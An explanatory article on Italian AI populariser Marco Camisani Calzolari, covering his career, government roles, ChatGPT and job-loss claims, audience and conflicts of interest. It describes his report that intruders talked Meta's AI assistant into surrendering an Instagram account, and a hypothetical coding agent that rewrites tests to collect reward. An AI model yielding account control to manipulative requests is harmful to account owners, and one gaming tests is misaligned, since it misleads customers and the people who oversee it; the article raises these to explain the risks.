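# Marco Camisani Calzolari's Social-Video Explainers on ChatGPT and Generative AI

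## Who is Marco Camisani Calzolari, and how do his AI videos work?

Marco Camisani Calzolari, born in Milan in 1969, is an Italian-British lecturer, author and television presenter who explains digital technology to the Italian public. His explainers are short videos or posts, each about one tool, event or risk. Many recent ones concern ChatGPT and other generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data. In Italpress' *Camisani Calzolari “Con l’IA è facile entusiasmarsi, ma serve prudenza”* (2026), a news agency item, he calls himself cautious and says he uses AI and suggests that others use it, with every precaution.

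### A career in technology slots

He came to the subject through business. eSkills for Jobs' *Marco Camisani Calzolari*, a profile from his London years, dates his work on the internet to 1994 and describes him as a serial entrepreneur and digital communication consultant. He moved into television in 2001, presenting *MisterWeb* on the channel La7, and hosted the talk show *Digitalk* in 2004. In 2008 he moved to Britain, where he founded several start-ups, but he kept appearing on Italian radio and television. Between 2012 and 2017 he did about a hundred slots for the morning news on the radio station RTL 102.5. From 2014 to 2017 he also had a feature called Digital First Aid on *Uno Mattina*, a programme on the state broadcaster's first channel, Rai 1.

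In 2012 he published a study of the Twitter followers of well-known people and companies. His algorithm looked for signs of a human user (a name, a picture, normal punctuation, at least 50 posts, more than 30 followers) and treated accounts without them as probable bots. The results, which the international press reported, cast doubt on whether the followers of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, among others, were real. However, the test also counts against real people who read a lot but seldom post.

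His best-known television job began in 2017, when he became digital correspondent of *Striscia la Notizia*, a satirical news programme on the commercial channel Canale 5. The programme presented real scoops as variety entertainment, according to Il Foglio's *The Italians who called it ‘Striscia la notizia’* (2026), and viewers sent the editors an average of three thousand tips a week. Biographies that still give this as his current job are out of date, because the programme broadcast its last episode in February 2026, after 38 years. The company says it is on a break.

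He has also taught at universities since 2007, first at the University of Milan and IULM, also in Milan, then from 2017 to 2023 at the European University of Rome. Those posts were in corporate communication, digital marketing and digital communication. In 2024 he took over an elective called Cyber-Humanities in the medical degree at Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan, where he also coordinates a master's course in communicating science and health. His academic field is how people use and talk about technology rather than computer science, which is relevant when he explains how a system works internally.

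His books share this theme. They include *Escape from Facebook* (2012), aimed at businesses that thought a social network was all the marketing they needed, *The Fake News Bible* (2018) and *Cyberhumanism* (2023). Cyberhumanism is his name for the view that people should direct digital technology rather than be directed by it. AbeBooks' *Marco Camisani Calzolari*, an author biography on the bookseller's site, describes his mission as making the digital world easier to understand and use.

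He also has his own AI product. According to *Marco Camisani Calzolari*, his page on the Champions Speakers booking agency's site, he founded EthicsProfile in 2025. The agency describes it as a personal AI system that gives users control over how the AI "thinks, responds and decides". Viewers who hear him recommend that people keep control of AI may want to know that he runs a company built on that idea.

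### His work for the state

The Italian government put Camisani Calzolari on its first AI strategy committee in autumn 2023. AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), the state digital agency's 9 November press release presenting the thirteen members, lists him as a "divulgatore scientifico", a populariser of science. Most of the others were professors of computer science, engineering, law or management, and one was Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on AI. The committee wrote Italy's AI strategy for 2024 to 2026 and had fourteen members by the time AgID announced the full text.

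A second committee is now updating that strategy for 2026 to 2028. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), the prime minister's office, set it up by a decree of 6 May and gave it until 31 January 2027, though it can be revived afterwards. Five of the original thirteen members are on it, including Camisani Calzolari, who is now listed under "institutional communication". Members get no fee or expenses.

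The committee's members also work under official secrecy. The decree forbids them to spread the contents of meetings or the results of the committee's studies through any information channel or media outlet. This restricts what Camisani Calzolari can say when he explains AI in public, which he does almost every day. He can discuss the published strategy, but he may not tell viewers what the members disagreed about while preparing it. Champions Speakers advertises a talk by him called "AI Governance from the Inside", based on his experience in the strategy committee and other bodies, and promises that it will cover what technology companies resisted. This need not conflict with the secrecy rule, because the talk may draw on the first committee and the 2026 decree governs only the second.

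His other public work is also mostly communication. The State Police have made him the public face of campaigns against online fraud, including one with Airbnb on booking holidays safely, and named him an honorary officer in 2024. Since 2023 he has advised the government's Department for Digital Transformation on digital skills. He has also fronted its campaigns for the electronic identity card and for local help desks that help people use digital services. The National Cybersecurity Agency took him on as an expert in August 2024. That October he joined a European Commission working group on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps the makers of large models comply with the EU's AI Act. The evidence for the cybersecurity and EU posts is weaker than for the committees. Champions Speakers lists both under 2024, but its page is meant to win bookings and doesn't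 show how much work either post involved.

Camisani Calzolari therefore explains technology both on his own behalf and on the government's. This may matter little for AI in general, but it matters more for a subject such as digital identity, where he has promoted the official product.

### What a language model does

ChatGPT is a conversational service that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. During training, the program predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, then slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right word more likely, and it repeats this across an enormous quantity of writing. Further training usually gets it to follow instructions and answer questions instead of only continuing a text. When someone types a question, the model calculates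 how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A mechanism called attention lets it use the earlier words that are relevant to the next one, which is why it can stay on topic in a long conversation. Nothing in this prediction process checks whether a sentence is true. The model will correctly name Rome as the capital of Italy because that answer appears in countless texts, but if asked about the life of an obscure local painter, it may produce dates and exhibitions that never existed, in the same assured tone. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Many services now let the model search the web or use other tools, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Dari (2025), in *Intelligenza Artificiale*, an explanation for Italian secondary schools, calls ChatGPT an intelligent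 "stochastic parrot", a machine that recombines known material by probability without real understanding. The phrase is a useful reminder to check the answers, but it understates what the models can do, since a system trained by prediction can still solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in its training text.

### Four minutes at a time

The explainers go out as social posts and videos, and he also runs a podcast, which is the easiest part of the output to count. In February 2025 My Podcast Data's *Marco Camisani Calzolari Podcast* recorded 240 episodes with an average length of four minutes and twelve seconds, about one every six days. That comes to some seventeen hours of audio. By June 2026 the total on Rephonic's *Marco Camisani Calzolari Podcast*, another directory, had reached 497. He had therefore published more episodes in about sixteen months than in the four years before, at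 an average of one every two days. (Rephonic describes the podcast as daily, which may be true of the latest months and is too high for the period as a whole.)

Four minutes is enough for roughly six hundred spoken words, or one idea and an example. The podcast began around 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it started as a series about digital life in general and covered generative AI later. The episode counts don't show when this happened, but by June 2026 at least three of the four latest episodes on Rephonic were about AI.

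It is harder to tell how closely the podcast follows the videos. In the notes to an episode on shadow AI (the use of AI tools at work without the employer's knowledge or approval), he tells people that he will add a comment "to the post" with a link to an earlier video. Since a podcast has no post to comment on, he evidently wrote the text for a social network and reused it. The notes are therefore a fair record of his social texts, but they do not establish that the podcast audio is the soundtrack of the videos.

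All 497 episodes are available to listen to, but Rephonic prints only the openings of the latest four, about forty words each, or perhaps twenty seconds read aloud. Those four are under one per cent of the episodes and all come from the same short period. The series is also mixed, and one earlier episode is, according to its title, a clip from a presentation Camisani Calzolari gave at a master's course. The four openings are good evidence of how he started episodes in mid-2026, but they cannot show how he usually develops or finishes an explanation.

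The most carefully built of the videos is about a hijacked account. He begins with the result, that somebody has taken control of the Obama White House's Instagram account. Next he rules out the two causes viewers would think of first, a virus and phishing (tricking a person into handing over a password). He then gives the actual cause in everyday words, saying that the intruders talked to the AI assistant of Meta, Instagram's owner, until it "opened the door" to them. After that he describes how far the trick had spread, with instructions circulating on the messaging service Telegram that weekend, and starts explaining the method with a VPN, a service that can hide where a connection comes from.

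A listener who knows nothing about security can follow every step of this, and each sentence answers a question raised by the one before. But the image of the door leaves out that a program that only produces text cannot let anyone into an account. For a conversation to have had this effect, the assistant presumably had some power over accounts, which would make it an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering. The danger comes from that power, and a viewer who remembers only the door could conclude that talking to any chatbot is enough to steal an account.

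The other three start differently. In the shadow AI piece, he opens with a one-sentence definition and says the problem has got worse since he last spoke about it. In another, he gives his advice almost at once. He says viewers will have seen videos by "fuffaguru" (roughly, hot-air gurus) who became AI experts in five minutes and cry "Assurdo!" ("absurd!") as they explain things. He tells viewers to treat the word as a sign of what they are dealing with. Anyone can apply this advice the same day, but it only tests tone, so a false claim made in a calm voice would pass.

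The last opening is a story Camisani Calzolari heard from a friend who recruits staff in New York. She had hired a young man who seemed perfect, with clean, confident, precise answers, but on his first day in the office he could do almost nothing. He then admitted to having used something, but the printed text breaks off before naming it. The story is second-hand and the friend is unnamed, so it makes a risk easy to picture but doesn't show how common it is. It also shows that Camisani Calzolari was finding material in the United States by 2026. He refers to New York as "here", and does the same with the United States in the shadow AI piece, while speaking in Italian to an audience at home.

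## What does he say ChatGPT and similar tools can do, and how does he advise people to use them?

Camisani Calzolari is in favour of using AI, but he advises taking every precaution because it is easy to get carried away by such extraordinary technology, as he told Italpress in an item published from New York on 10 November 2026. He didn't name any precautions in that sentence, and his concern there was the user's excitement rather than ChatGPT's mistakes or what happens to the things people type into it.

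He does think the tools are worth having. The local news site newsbiella.it reported from the Biella Digital Summit that, in his view, AI raises productivity if people use it correctly. The evidence for this is an undated headline that the news aggregator Zazoom reprinted in *L’intelligenza artificiale ci ucciderà tutti?* (2026). The claim is too general to test unless somebody says what correct use is, because if a company adopts ChatGPT and gets no faster, one can always answer that its staff used it badly.

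### Distrusting the word "Assurdo!"

He advises people to distrust instant experts who cry "Assurdo!", applying the same worry to other people's videos. This may help someone choose whom to learn from, but it doesn't help them use ChatGPT.

The rule is also awkward in 2026 because some of the true news about AI is astonishing. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. An honest presenter could call either of those absurd, and a viewer who has learned to discount astonishment would dismiss them along with the tricks. It is safer to ask whether the presenter shows the exact prompt and response, so that anyone can try it themselves.

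### AI that employees bring to work

In the shadow AI explainer, he defines the problem as AI that enters a company without anybody knowing. In a briefing for Italian companies, the consultancy Andersen (2025) gives the ordinary example of an employee who uses generative AI to write or quickly translate a document without following company policy.

At a company with no AI policy, the employee in Andersen's example would be breaking no rule, but by Camisani Calzolari's definition this would still be shadow AI, because management can't see it. His definition is more useful, since the document's text goes to the AI provider's servers whether or not a rule forbids it. The provider may keep the text and, depending on the account type and settings, use it to train later models. If the document contains customers' details, the employer can still be legally responsible for them under the GDPR, the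 EU's data protection law, even if it doesn't know where they have gone.

Andersen goes further and says that shadow AI can lead to a large-scale cyberattack. A quick translation puts confidential text in one more place from which it can leak. That doesn't let an attacker in by itself, but an attacker could use the text to make a fraudulent message more convincing. The consultancy also warns that criminals use AI to produce realistic phishing emails and deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people), which is a separate risk that would remain even if employees stopped using ChatGPT.

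In the opening that Rephonic prints, he gives no figure for his claim that shadow AI has got worse. This is the only one of the four 2026 openings in which he compares the present with an earlier explainer. The comparison is about a risk, not what the models can do, so it doesn't show whether he changed his account of ChatGPT as the models improved between 2023 and 2025. None of the four openings includes advice on checking answers or on which personal data to keep out of a chatbot.

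### An assistant with too much power

His most specific claim about what an AI system can do concerns an attack involving Meta's assistant and the Obama White House's Instagram account. The opening cites no news report or statement from Meta, so his word is the only evidence it gives for the attack.

The kind of failure he describes is plausible, because a language model works from the text it receives, and a good liar's request can look just like one from the account's real owner. Developers can train an assistant to refuse suspicious requests, which makes the trick work less often but doesn't rule it out. Ordinary software outside the model can protect the account better by requiring proof of identity before any change, whatever the assistant has said.

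Only the company can build that. The public is usually advised to choose strong passwords and look out for phishing, but Camisani Calzolari says that neither weak passwords nor phishing was involved here, and a strong password is of little use if the company's own assistant gives the account away. The story is more useful to a business about to connect a chatbot to its customer records, because the business can still decide what the chatbot can change.

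None of these 2026 statements names a task that AI cannot do, so they are hard to prove wrong. A list of tasks ChatGPT couldn't do in 2023 would now be badly out of date.

He comes closest to describing a limit in a talk he gave in Lucca on 11 October 2026. According to the summary on Zazoom, the talk leads to the question of who will guide machines when they can act as well as answer. By then, agents were already doing long pieces of software work on their own, and in his own explainer from earlier that year, an assistant had acted on an account. The question is about control, and the wording may be the summary writer's, but it could leave a listener thinking that AI agents had yet to arrive.

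## What does he say about jobs, false information and human control?

Two days before the Lucca talk, the newspaper Corriere della Sera published an interview with Camisani Calzolari. According to its headline, which Zazoom reprints, he thinks the first people to lose their jobs with AI will be those who don't use it. The headline is the only source for this prediction, and it doesn't include his reasons. Taken literally, the prediction is only about who loses their jobs first, so it would still be correct if people who use AI lost theirs later.

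### Who loses a job first

The prediction rests on a sensible idea. Suppose ten junior employees at an insurance company each process ten claims a day, and AI lets anyone who uses it process twenty. If two of them refuse to use it and the company has to cut two people, it will probably choose those two. But if the company still receives only a hundred claims a day, five people with AI can do all the work, so it can drop five employees even if all ten have become excellent users. If faster processing brings in more customers, it may keep everybody. His advice to use AI can help an employee compare better with her colleagues, but it gives her no control over how many people the company needs.

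The company might also stop hiring instead of dismissing anyone. Someone who never gets a first job doesn't count as dismissed, even if she is good with ChatGPT.

This matters because much of the concern is about young workers. In *Intelligenza artificiale in azienda*, published in Panorama magazine, Ferruti (2026) reports that a Harvard study shows a fall in junior staff where AI is present. Camisani Calzolari's prediction can be tested against a fall like that only if companies dismissed juniors, by checking whether those who didn't use AI went first. It doesn't apply if companies stopped recruiting. Any study of such a fall also has to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as a technology company cutting back after hiring too many people.

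The *Domani* newspaper article *È la prima generazione laureata con ChatGpt. Ora incombe il lavoro* is about people who have already followed his advice. According to its summary, AI is replacing more and more entry-level roles, especially in technology and manufacturing, which is a further obstacle for young graduates who are well used to ChatGPT. Knowing the tool hasn't removed that obstacle, although it may still help them compete with other graduates for the jobs that remain.

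*Alla scoperta di Musk con Stefano Feltri*, in the newsletter vincos, summarises a study in which the share of workers using generative AI rose from 30.1% in December 2024 to 45.9% in June 2025. It adds that adoption may be slower in Europe. More than half the workers in the study still didn't use generative AI in mid-2025, so an employer could hardly have chosen whom to dismiss on that basis alone. As the share of users rises, using AI also stops distinguishing one worker from another.

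The same study found that adoption was higher among graduates, people on high incomes, men and the young. This makes his prediction hard to test, even with good data on dismissals. Well-paid graduates may be harder to replace for reasons unrelated to AI, so users would look safer than non-users even if using AI did nothing to protect their jobs. The young fit his prediction less easily, because they are among the most likely to use AI but also depend most on entry-level jobs. He could still be right, since the juniors who avoid AI within a single company may still be dismissed first.

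About a third of the people in the study used generative AI every working day, but for less than fifteen hours a week. Vincos reports that it mostly complemented human work, which is encouraging for anyone who takes Camisani Calzolari's advice. But the findings describe mid-2025, and AI agents can now take over much longer tasks than the chatbots most people used then.

The largest job-loss figures in the Italian press are also inconclusive. Avico (2026), in *IA, quasi mezzo milione di persone già licenziate*, a news article from June, reports almost half a million jobs lost in three years for reasons directly or indirectly connected with AI, 142,000 of them in Europe, citing the website ailayoffs.live. "Indirectly" could cover a great deal, including cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI. The headline also presents the lost jobs as people already dismissed, and one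 worker in four as at risk of replacement. The one-in-four figure comes from Consumers' Forum, a body of consumer associations and businesses, which puts 25% of world employment (34% in rich countries) in occupations potentially exposed to AI. An occupation is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks, which is far short of replacing everyone in it.

Avico's list of the occupations most at risk is more informative than the totals. It includes administrative assistants, call-centre staff, bank and post-office clerks, cashiers and translators. A translator may be an expert user of ChatGPT and still lose customers who now use it to translate for themselves.

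### What an employer can't see in an interview

Camisani Calzolari tells the story of a New York recruit who seemed perfect until his first day. Rephonic gives only the opening, which stops at "ha usato un" ("he used a"), so what the recruit admitted to using is missing. If it was an AI tool, as seems likely, the story fits the Corriere headline badly, because he was the sort of person the headline describes as safer, yet he was no use to the company.

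Zazoom's *Sai usare ChatGPT? dice poco* (2026), a summary of an article from the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, describes a similar case. A candidate for an office job in sales prepares a client proposal in a few minutes, with tidy text, a convincing presentation and no obvious mistakes. The article uses this example to argue that employers learn little by asking candidates whether they can use ChatGPT. The proposal doesn't show whether she would notice a wrong price or a delivery date the company can't meet. An interviewer could test this by putting such a mistake into the document and asking her to check it without ChatGPT.

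The same difference exists among people who already have jobs. Ferruti reports that Datlas Group tested its own employees and found that some delegated everything to AI while others learned faster. Both groups use AI, so "Use AI or go first" is incomplete advice. Camisani Calzolari's remark in Biella that AI raises productivity if people use it correctly is better because it at least includes the condition.

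The headline could also worsen shadow AI, a problem he warns about elsewhere. An employee who believes that non-users will lose their jobs first, and whose employer provides no AI tool, has a strong reason to open a private account and say nothing. His advice to Italpress a month later, to use AI with every precaution, discourages this, but a frightened employee is more likely to remember the threat. An employer who wants staff to follow both pieces of advice has to give them an approved tool and tell them what they may put into it.

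### Checking what is real

He was working on online fakery long before generative AI became popular, with the Twitter study in 2012 and *The Fake News Bible* in 2018. None of the four openings from his mid-2026 explainers is about invented images or cloned voices, or includes a method for spotting them.

Telling fake accounts from real ones has become much harder since the 2012 study, because software can now fake the signs of a human user that his algorithm looked for. A language model punctuates better than most people, an image generator can supply a profile photo, and a simple program can publish fifty posts in an afternoon. Getting followers takes a little more work, but they can be fake accounts too. Fakers in 2012 often didn't bother with the signs on his list, but faking them now takes almost no effort.

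His explainer on the Obama White House's Instagram account shows that another common check, looking at who published a post, can fail. An intruder had taken control of the real account, so a viewer who confirmed the account's name would still have trusted the wrong person.

Checking a message against an outside source still works. Someone who gets a call in a relative's voice asking for money can hang up and ring the relative's usual number. People can also look for the earliest appearance of a surprising photograph, or open the law or study that a chatbot makes a claim about. These are standard precautions and not specifically his.

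Camisani Calzolari comes closest to stating a personal rule in the subheading of the Corriere interview, which Zazoom also reprints. He says his children knew perfectly well how to use a smartphone without being fooled, but he turned on all the parental-control filters anyway. He was talking about children and phones, so this isn't a method for detecting AI fakes. But although he explains technology for a living, he didn't rely on explanation alone at home, even with children he considered well prepared. Most adults who watch his videos have nobody to set up the filters for them.

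### Who directs the machines?

Camisani Calzolari opened his talk at the Pianeta Terra Festival, in Lucca's botanical garden, by asking "L'intelligenza artificiale ci ucciderà tutti?" ("Will artificial intelligence kill us all?"). Less than four weeks earlier, Zazoom had carried almost the same words as a statement from a research engineer who had recently left an AI centre, along with the claim that it was too late to stop it. According to the summary of the talk, he used the question to ask who will guide machines once they can act, not to predict an apocalypse, and he offered cyberhumanism as a principle to follow.

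The cyberhumanist idea, according to his author biography on AbeBooks, is that technology should be "a tool in the hands of man". The Lucca summary applies this principle to school, work, rights and Europe's technological autonomy, but it contains no specific demands in any of these areas, so the principle's practical implications are open to argument.

A pupil who asks ChatGPT for an essay and hands it in has directed the tool, but she has done none of the thinking the essay was meant to make her do. A school that wanted pupils to stay in charge would have to decide which parts of the work they must be able to do alone. Similarly, a clerk who has to approve an AI system's decisions every few seconds is formally in control but will, in practice, approve nearly all of them. If her employer wants her judgement, it has to give her time to use it and the authority to refuse.

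European autonomy raises a different difficulty, because "people" could mean citizens or it could mean governments and companies. If an Italian hospital depends on an American company's model, that company can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. A European supplier would have the same power, but European courts and regulators could reach it more easily. Doctors and patients might still have no more say over the system than before. Camisani Calzolari also advises the Italian government on its AI strategy, so it would be useful to know which kind of control he would put first when the two conflict.

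There are good reasons for his turn from extinction to human responsibility. Companies decide which AI systems to build, and businesses decide what to connect them to, but "Will AI kill us all?" makes AI sound like an outside threat that people can only wait for. If he is right about the Instagram attack, somebody at Meta chose to give an assistant power over accounts and could have chosen differently. For that person, asking what the assistant could change without permission, and who could stop it, would have been more useful than estimating the chance of extinction. Those questions are worth asking however likely one thinks catastrophe is, because limits on an agent's powers also prevent ordinary fraud. They also keep the blame on the company, which a court can fine, rather than on the model.

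However, asking who will guide the machines assumes that they will follow that guidance, which many people who fear extinction doubt. They think a system trained to succeed at tasks may learn to pursue success in ways its users never wanted, and that the more capable it is, the harder this will be to notice and stop. If they are right, putting a responsible person in charge is necessary but won't be enough.

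Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests. The agent gets the same reward whether it fixes the program or rewrites the tests so that any program passes. If rewriting the tests earns rewards often enough, the agent may keep doing this for a customer who wanted a working program. Explaining the goal more clearly may not help, because the agent can understand what the customer wants and still do what its training rewarded.

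A defender of cyberhumanism could fairly reply that a person chose the reward and could have stopped the agent from editing the tests. This supports Camisani Calzolari's emphasis on responsibility. But the developer has to foresee a trick to forbid it. A company that buys the finished agent is in a weaker position, since it had no part in the training and may not find out what the agent learned until something goes wrong.

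The Lucca summary includes no answer from Camisani Calzolari to this objection. His principle could accommodate it if "directing" a machine included being able to stop it when it ignores instructions. That would require a shutdown control that the agent can't reach, and somebody would have to test that control before giving the agent real work.

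## Who watches the explainers, and how have they been received?

Camisani Calzolari says he has two million followers on social media. The figure comes from the headline of his Corriere della Sera interview of 9 October 2026, which Zazoom reprints, and is a total for all his accounts, with no breakdown by platform. Anyone who follows him on both Instagram and TikTok is probably counted twice, so the number of people is likely lower. In the same headline, he says that as a user he doesn't waste time on social media.

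Camisani Calzolari knows that follower counts can mislead, having studied in 2012 how many of other people's Twitter followers were real. There is no evidence that his own followers are fake, but someone who followed him years ago for a tip about phone scams may never have seen one of his videos about ChatGPT.

The podcast gives a second, smaller measure. In June 2026 it ranked 13th among technology-news podcasts on Apple's Italian chart, according to Rephonic, and 192nd among all Italian news podcasts. It also reached 240th in the British technology-news chart, which is respectable for a show in Italian. The ranks don't measure how many people listen, though, and 13th place in a small category may not require many listeners. The number of episodes roughly doubled between February 2025 and June 2026, but that only shows how much he publishes. The extra episodes may even have improved his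 chart position, because each listener can play more episodes when they come out more often.

Rephonic also lists shows his subscribers tend to follow, including *Il Disinformatico*, from the Swiss public broadcaster RSI, and *Geopop*, about science in everyday life. This suggests that some of his podcast listeners already look for this kind of explanation and may need it less than people who would never look for it.

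Television made it easier to reach people who were not looking for his advice. Terrapinn's *Marco Camisani Calzolari* (2025), a promotional biography on a conference organiser's website, credits him with explaining digital subjects to "millions of viewers" on *Striscia la Notizia*. It gives no ratings, but a satirical programme on a national channel would have brought his advice to many people who had tuned in for the comedy. Since the programme went off the air in February 2026, he has depended more on followers and on platforms' recommendation of his videos.

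He also speaks to live audiences, and Champions Speakers counts more than 500 of his speeches. In June 2026 he was due to speak at the Guerrieri in Matera, in southern Italy, about how AI will change decision-making in local companies. Zazoom's notice for the event, *Matera l'IA guida le imprese* (2026), advertises practical strategies for growth and no theory. Business owners at such an event want something different from the pensioners he also addresses, who may be worried about a strange phone call.

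Neither Rephonic nor the press coverage gives view or comment counts for individual AI videos, so it isn't possible to tell whether, for instance, the explainer about the Obama White House's Instagram account did better than the one about shadow AI.

### Honours

Three Italian institutions honoured Camisani Calzolari in 2024. On 14 May he became a Knight of the Order of the Star of Italy (Cavaliere dell'Ordine della Stella d'Italia). Italy uses this order mainly to reward people who strengthen its ties with other countries, which fits his background, as he moved to Britain in 2008 and took British citizenship. His podcast biography gives his title as "Cavaliere della Repubblica" of that order, but Italians usually associate "Cavaliere della Repubblica" with a different honour, the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic.

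The State Police made him an honorary officer (Poliziotto ad honorem) for his work against cybercrime and for digital security. The title dates only from 2020. According to Polizia di Stato's *Terme di Caracalla*, a notice of a ceremony in Rome for three new honorary officers, it goes to outsiders whose actions have shown continuing closeness to the force's founding values. Recipients join the register of the national police association and become "ambassadors of legality". He was already the face of police campaigns against online fraud, so the police were thanking a collaborator. They could judge well whether he was useful to them, but they had less reason to examine what he tells people about language models.

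The University of Tuscia, in Viterbo, gave him its Sigillo d'Ateneo, the university seal, for spreading knowledge in Italy and abroad. Of the three, this comes closest to an award for the explainers, although the stated reason could also cover his lectures and books.

He also lists himself as a Freeman of the City of London, a status Champions Speakers dates to 2022. The City's papers name him among the applicants that June. People can apply for this status, so it is weaker evidence of what others think of his work.

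### Press and experts

The Italian press treats him largely as a television personality. Corriere published the October interview in its entertainment section and called him "il guru del digitale" in the subheading, although he warns viewers about "fuffaguru".

Coverage of his Lucca talk was friendly. The news site The Social Post said his opening question could immediately catch the audience's attention and that cyberhumanism offers "una bussola", a compass, for school and work. Another site, Bigodino, ran a headline that begins with the same dozen or so words as The Social Post's. The two may have worked from the same publicity material, in which case they amount to one favourable account. The summary on Zazoom includes no comment from an AI researcher or audience member.

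Champions Speakers says that Reuters, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Economist* have cited his work. For all of these except the *Financial Times*, the best-known reports appeared in 2012 and were about his study of fake Twitter followers. Foreign journalists evidently found that study newsworthy, but their reports can't show what anyone thinks of explainers he made more than ten years later.

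Technology journalists, AI researchers and fact-checkers appear to have published no substantial criticism of his AI explainers. This is mild evidence in his favour, since a fact-checker could easily have written about a serious error shown to a large audience. But experts have little reason to watch four-minute videos for beginners, and advice as general as "use it with every precaution" contains almost nothing to check.

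### Adviser, spokesman and founder

His independence is the harder question about his reliability. He explains AI to the public while advising the state and appearing in its campaigns. He also sells talks, consults for companies and runs his AI company, EthicsProfile.

How much of this he discloses varies by source. In the podcast description that Rephonic reproduces, he calls himself a lecturer, consultant, author, science populariser, public figure and cyberhumanist, and adds his honours, but he doesn't mention EthicsProfile, the AI strategy committee or the cybersecurity agency. His author biography on AbeBooks mentions the committee. His much fuller biography on Terrapinn introduces him as the founder of EthicsProfile, then lists his state posts, his work as a police spokesman and his consulting for "many CEOs and executives", without naming any of them.

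None of this is secret, and he may well mention his roles in individual episodes. His face is on the government's campaigns, so many Italians will know about that connection. But a new listener who reads only the podcast description learns that he is an honorary police officer but not that he has an AI company. People at an industry conference get a better account of his interests than the public he is trying to protect, and one more sentence in the description would correct this.

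The Terrapinn biography also says that he chose "an independent professional path", which seems to mean that he works for himself. He appears to have no single employer who could tell him what to say, but a freelance consultant still has a reason to avoid upsetting clients.

The roles leave him less free than a full-time presenter would be, but they arguably improve his work by teaching him things he might not otherwise know. As a spokesman for the Postal Police, who investigate online crime, he can learn about a new fraud before most journalists do. Meetings with engineers and lawyers about national AI strategy should teach him things he couldn't get from a company's product announcement. Even EthicsProfile may help, because anyone who builds a service on a language model soon finds out how often it fails to follow instructions.

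His public roles seem most likely to constrain him on a few subjects. He helped write the national AI strategy, so he would find it awkward to tell viewers that it is weak, and the secrecy rule on the current committee limits him further. He would also find it awkward to criticise the electronic identity card, which he has advertised. If an Italian police force used AI to identify a suspect from a video and arrested the wrong man, the case would make a good explainer about how such systems fail, but he might hesitate to make it because he is an honorary police officer and fronts police campaigns. There is no evidence that he has ever dropped a subject for this reason, though viewers would have no way to know if he had.

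He also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the government, even though it doesn't pay him for his seat on the strategy committee. The seat helps to sell his talks. AI Speakers Agency, a second booking site with the same telephone number as Champions Speakers, lists the committee near the top of his credentials.

His commercial interest matters most when he talks about who should control AI. Terrapinn listed him as founder of EthicsProfile for a session at Identity Week America, an identity technology conference, on how to tailor AI agents to a user's ethical views. The session's question is reasonable, but his product promises something close to an answer. He asked the public in Lucca a similar question about who will guide the machines. He may have founded the company because he already believed in the principle, since *Cyberhumanism* came out in 2023 and EthicsProfile followed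 in 2025. Even so, he now gains more if people conclude that each user should set an AI's values than if they leave that to regulators.

His profession can also affect how he describes a problem. Champions Speakers lists a talk of his on why most cybersecurity failures are "communication failures". This is partly true, because phishing works by persuading people, but it is also a convenient diagnosis for a communication specialist, and it fits his own Instagram story badly. He says the intruders talked their way in, but an identity check would have stopped them more reliably than better communication. A company that took the diagnosis literally might pay for staff training and leave its chatbot's powers unchanged.

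These conflicts hardly matter for most everyday subjects. Viewers can judge his warning about employees who paste company documents into a private chatbot account without knowing about EthicsProfile. But it helps to know that he consults for companies, because a manager alarmed by the warning is a possible client.

### What viewers learn

All the audience figures measure reach, meaning how many people could have seen an explainer or, in the case of the chart, roughly how it compares with its competitors. They don't measure what viewers understood, since someone can watch every video to the end, enjoy them all and still believe that ChatGPT looks up each answer in a database.

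No one appears to have studied what his viewers learn. Asking followers whether they feel better informed wouldn't show whether they had learned anything, because people who like a presenter tend to say yes. Comparing their knowledge with that of other Italians wouldn't show it either, since people who follow a technology presenter probably knew more to begin with.

A fair test would be relatively cheap. A researcher could show the video about the Instagram account to a randomly chosen half of a few hundred adults, show the rest a video of the same length about something else, and question everyone a week later. The researcher could first ask why the intruders succeeded, then describe two chatbots, one that can only write text and one that can reset passwords, and ask which an attacker could use to take over an account. A viewer who remembers that Meta's assistant "opened the door" would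 do well on the first question but could easily fail the second.

The test would also have to measure behaviour. An office worker may be able to define shadow AI after watching an explainer and still paste a client's contract into ChatGPT, because she needs a translation quickly and her employer hasn't given her an approved tool.
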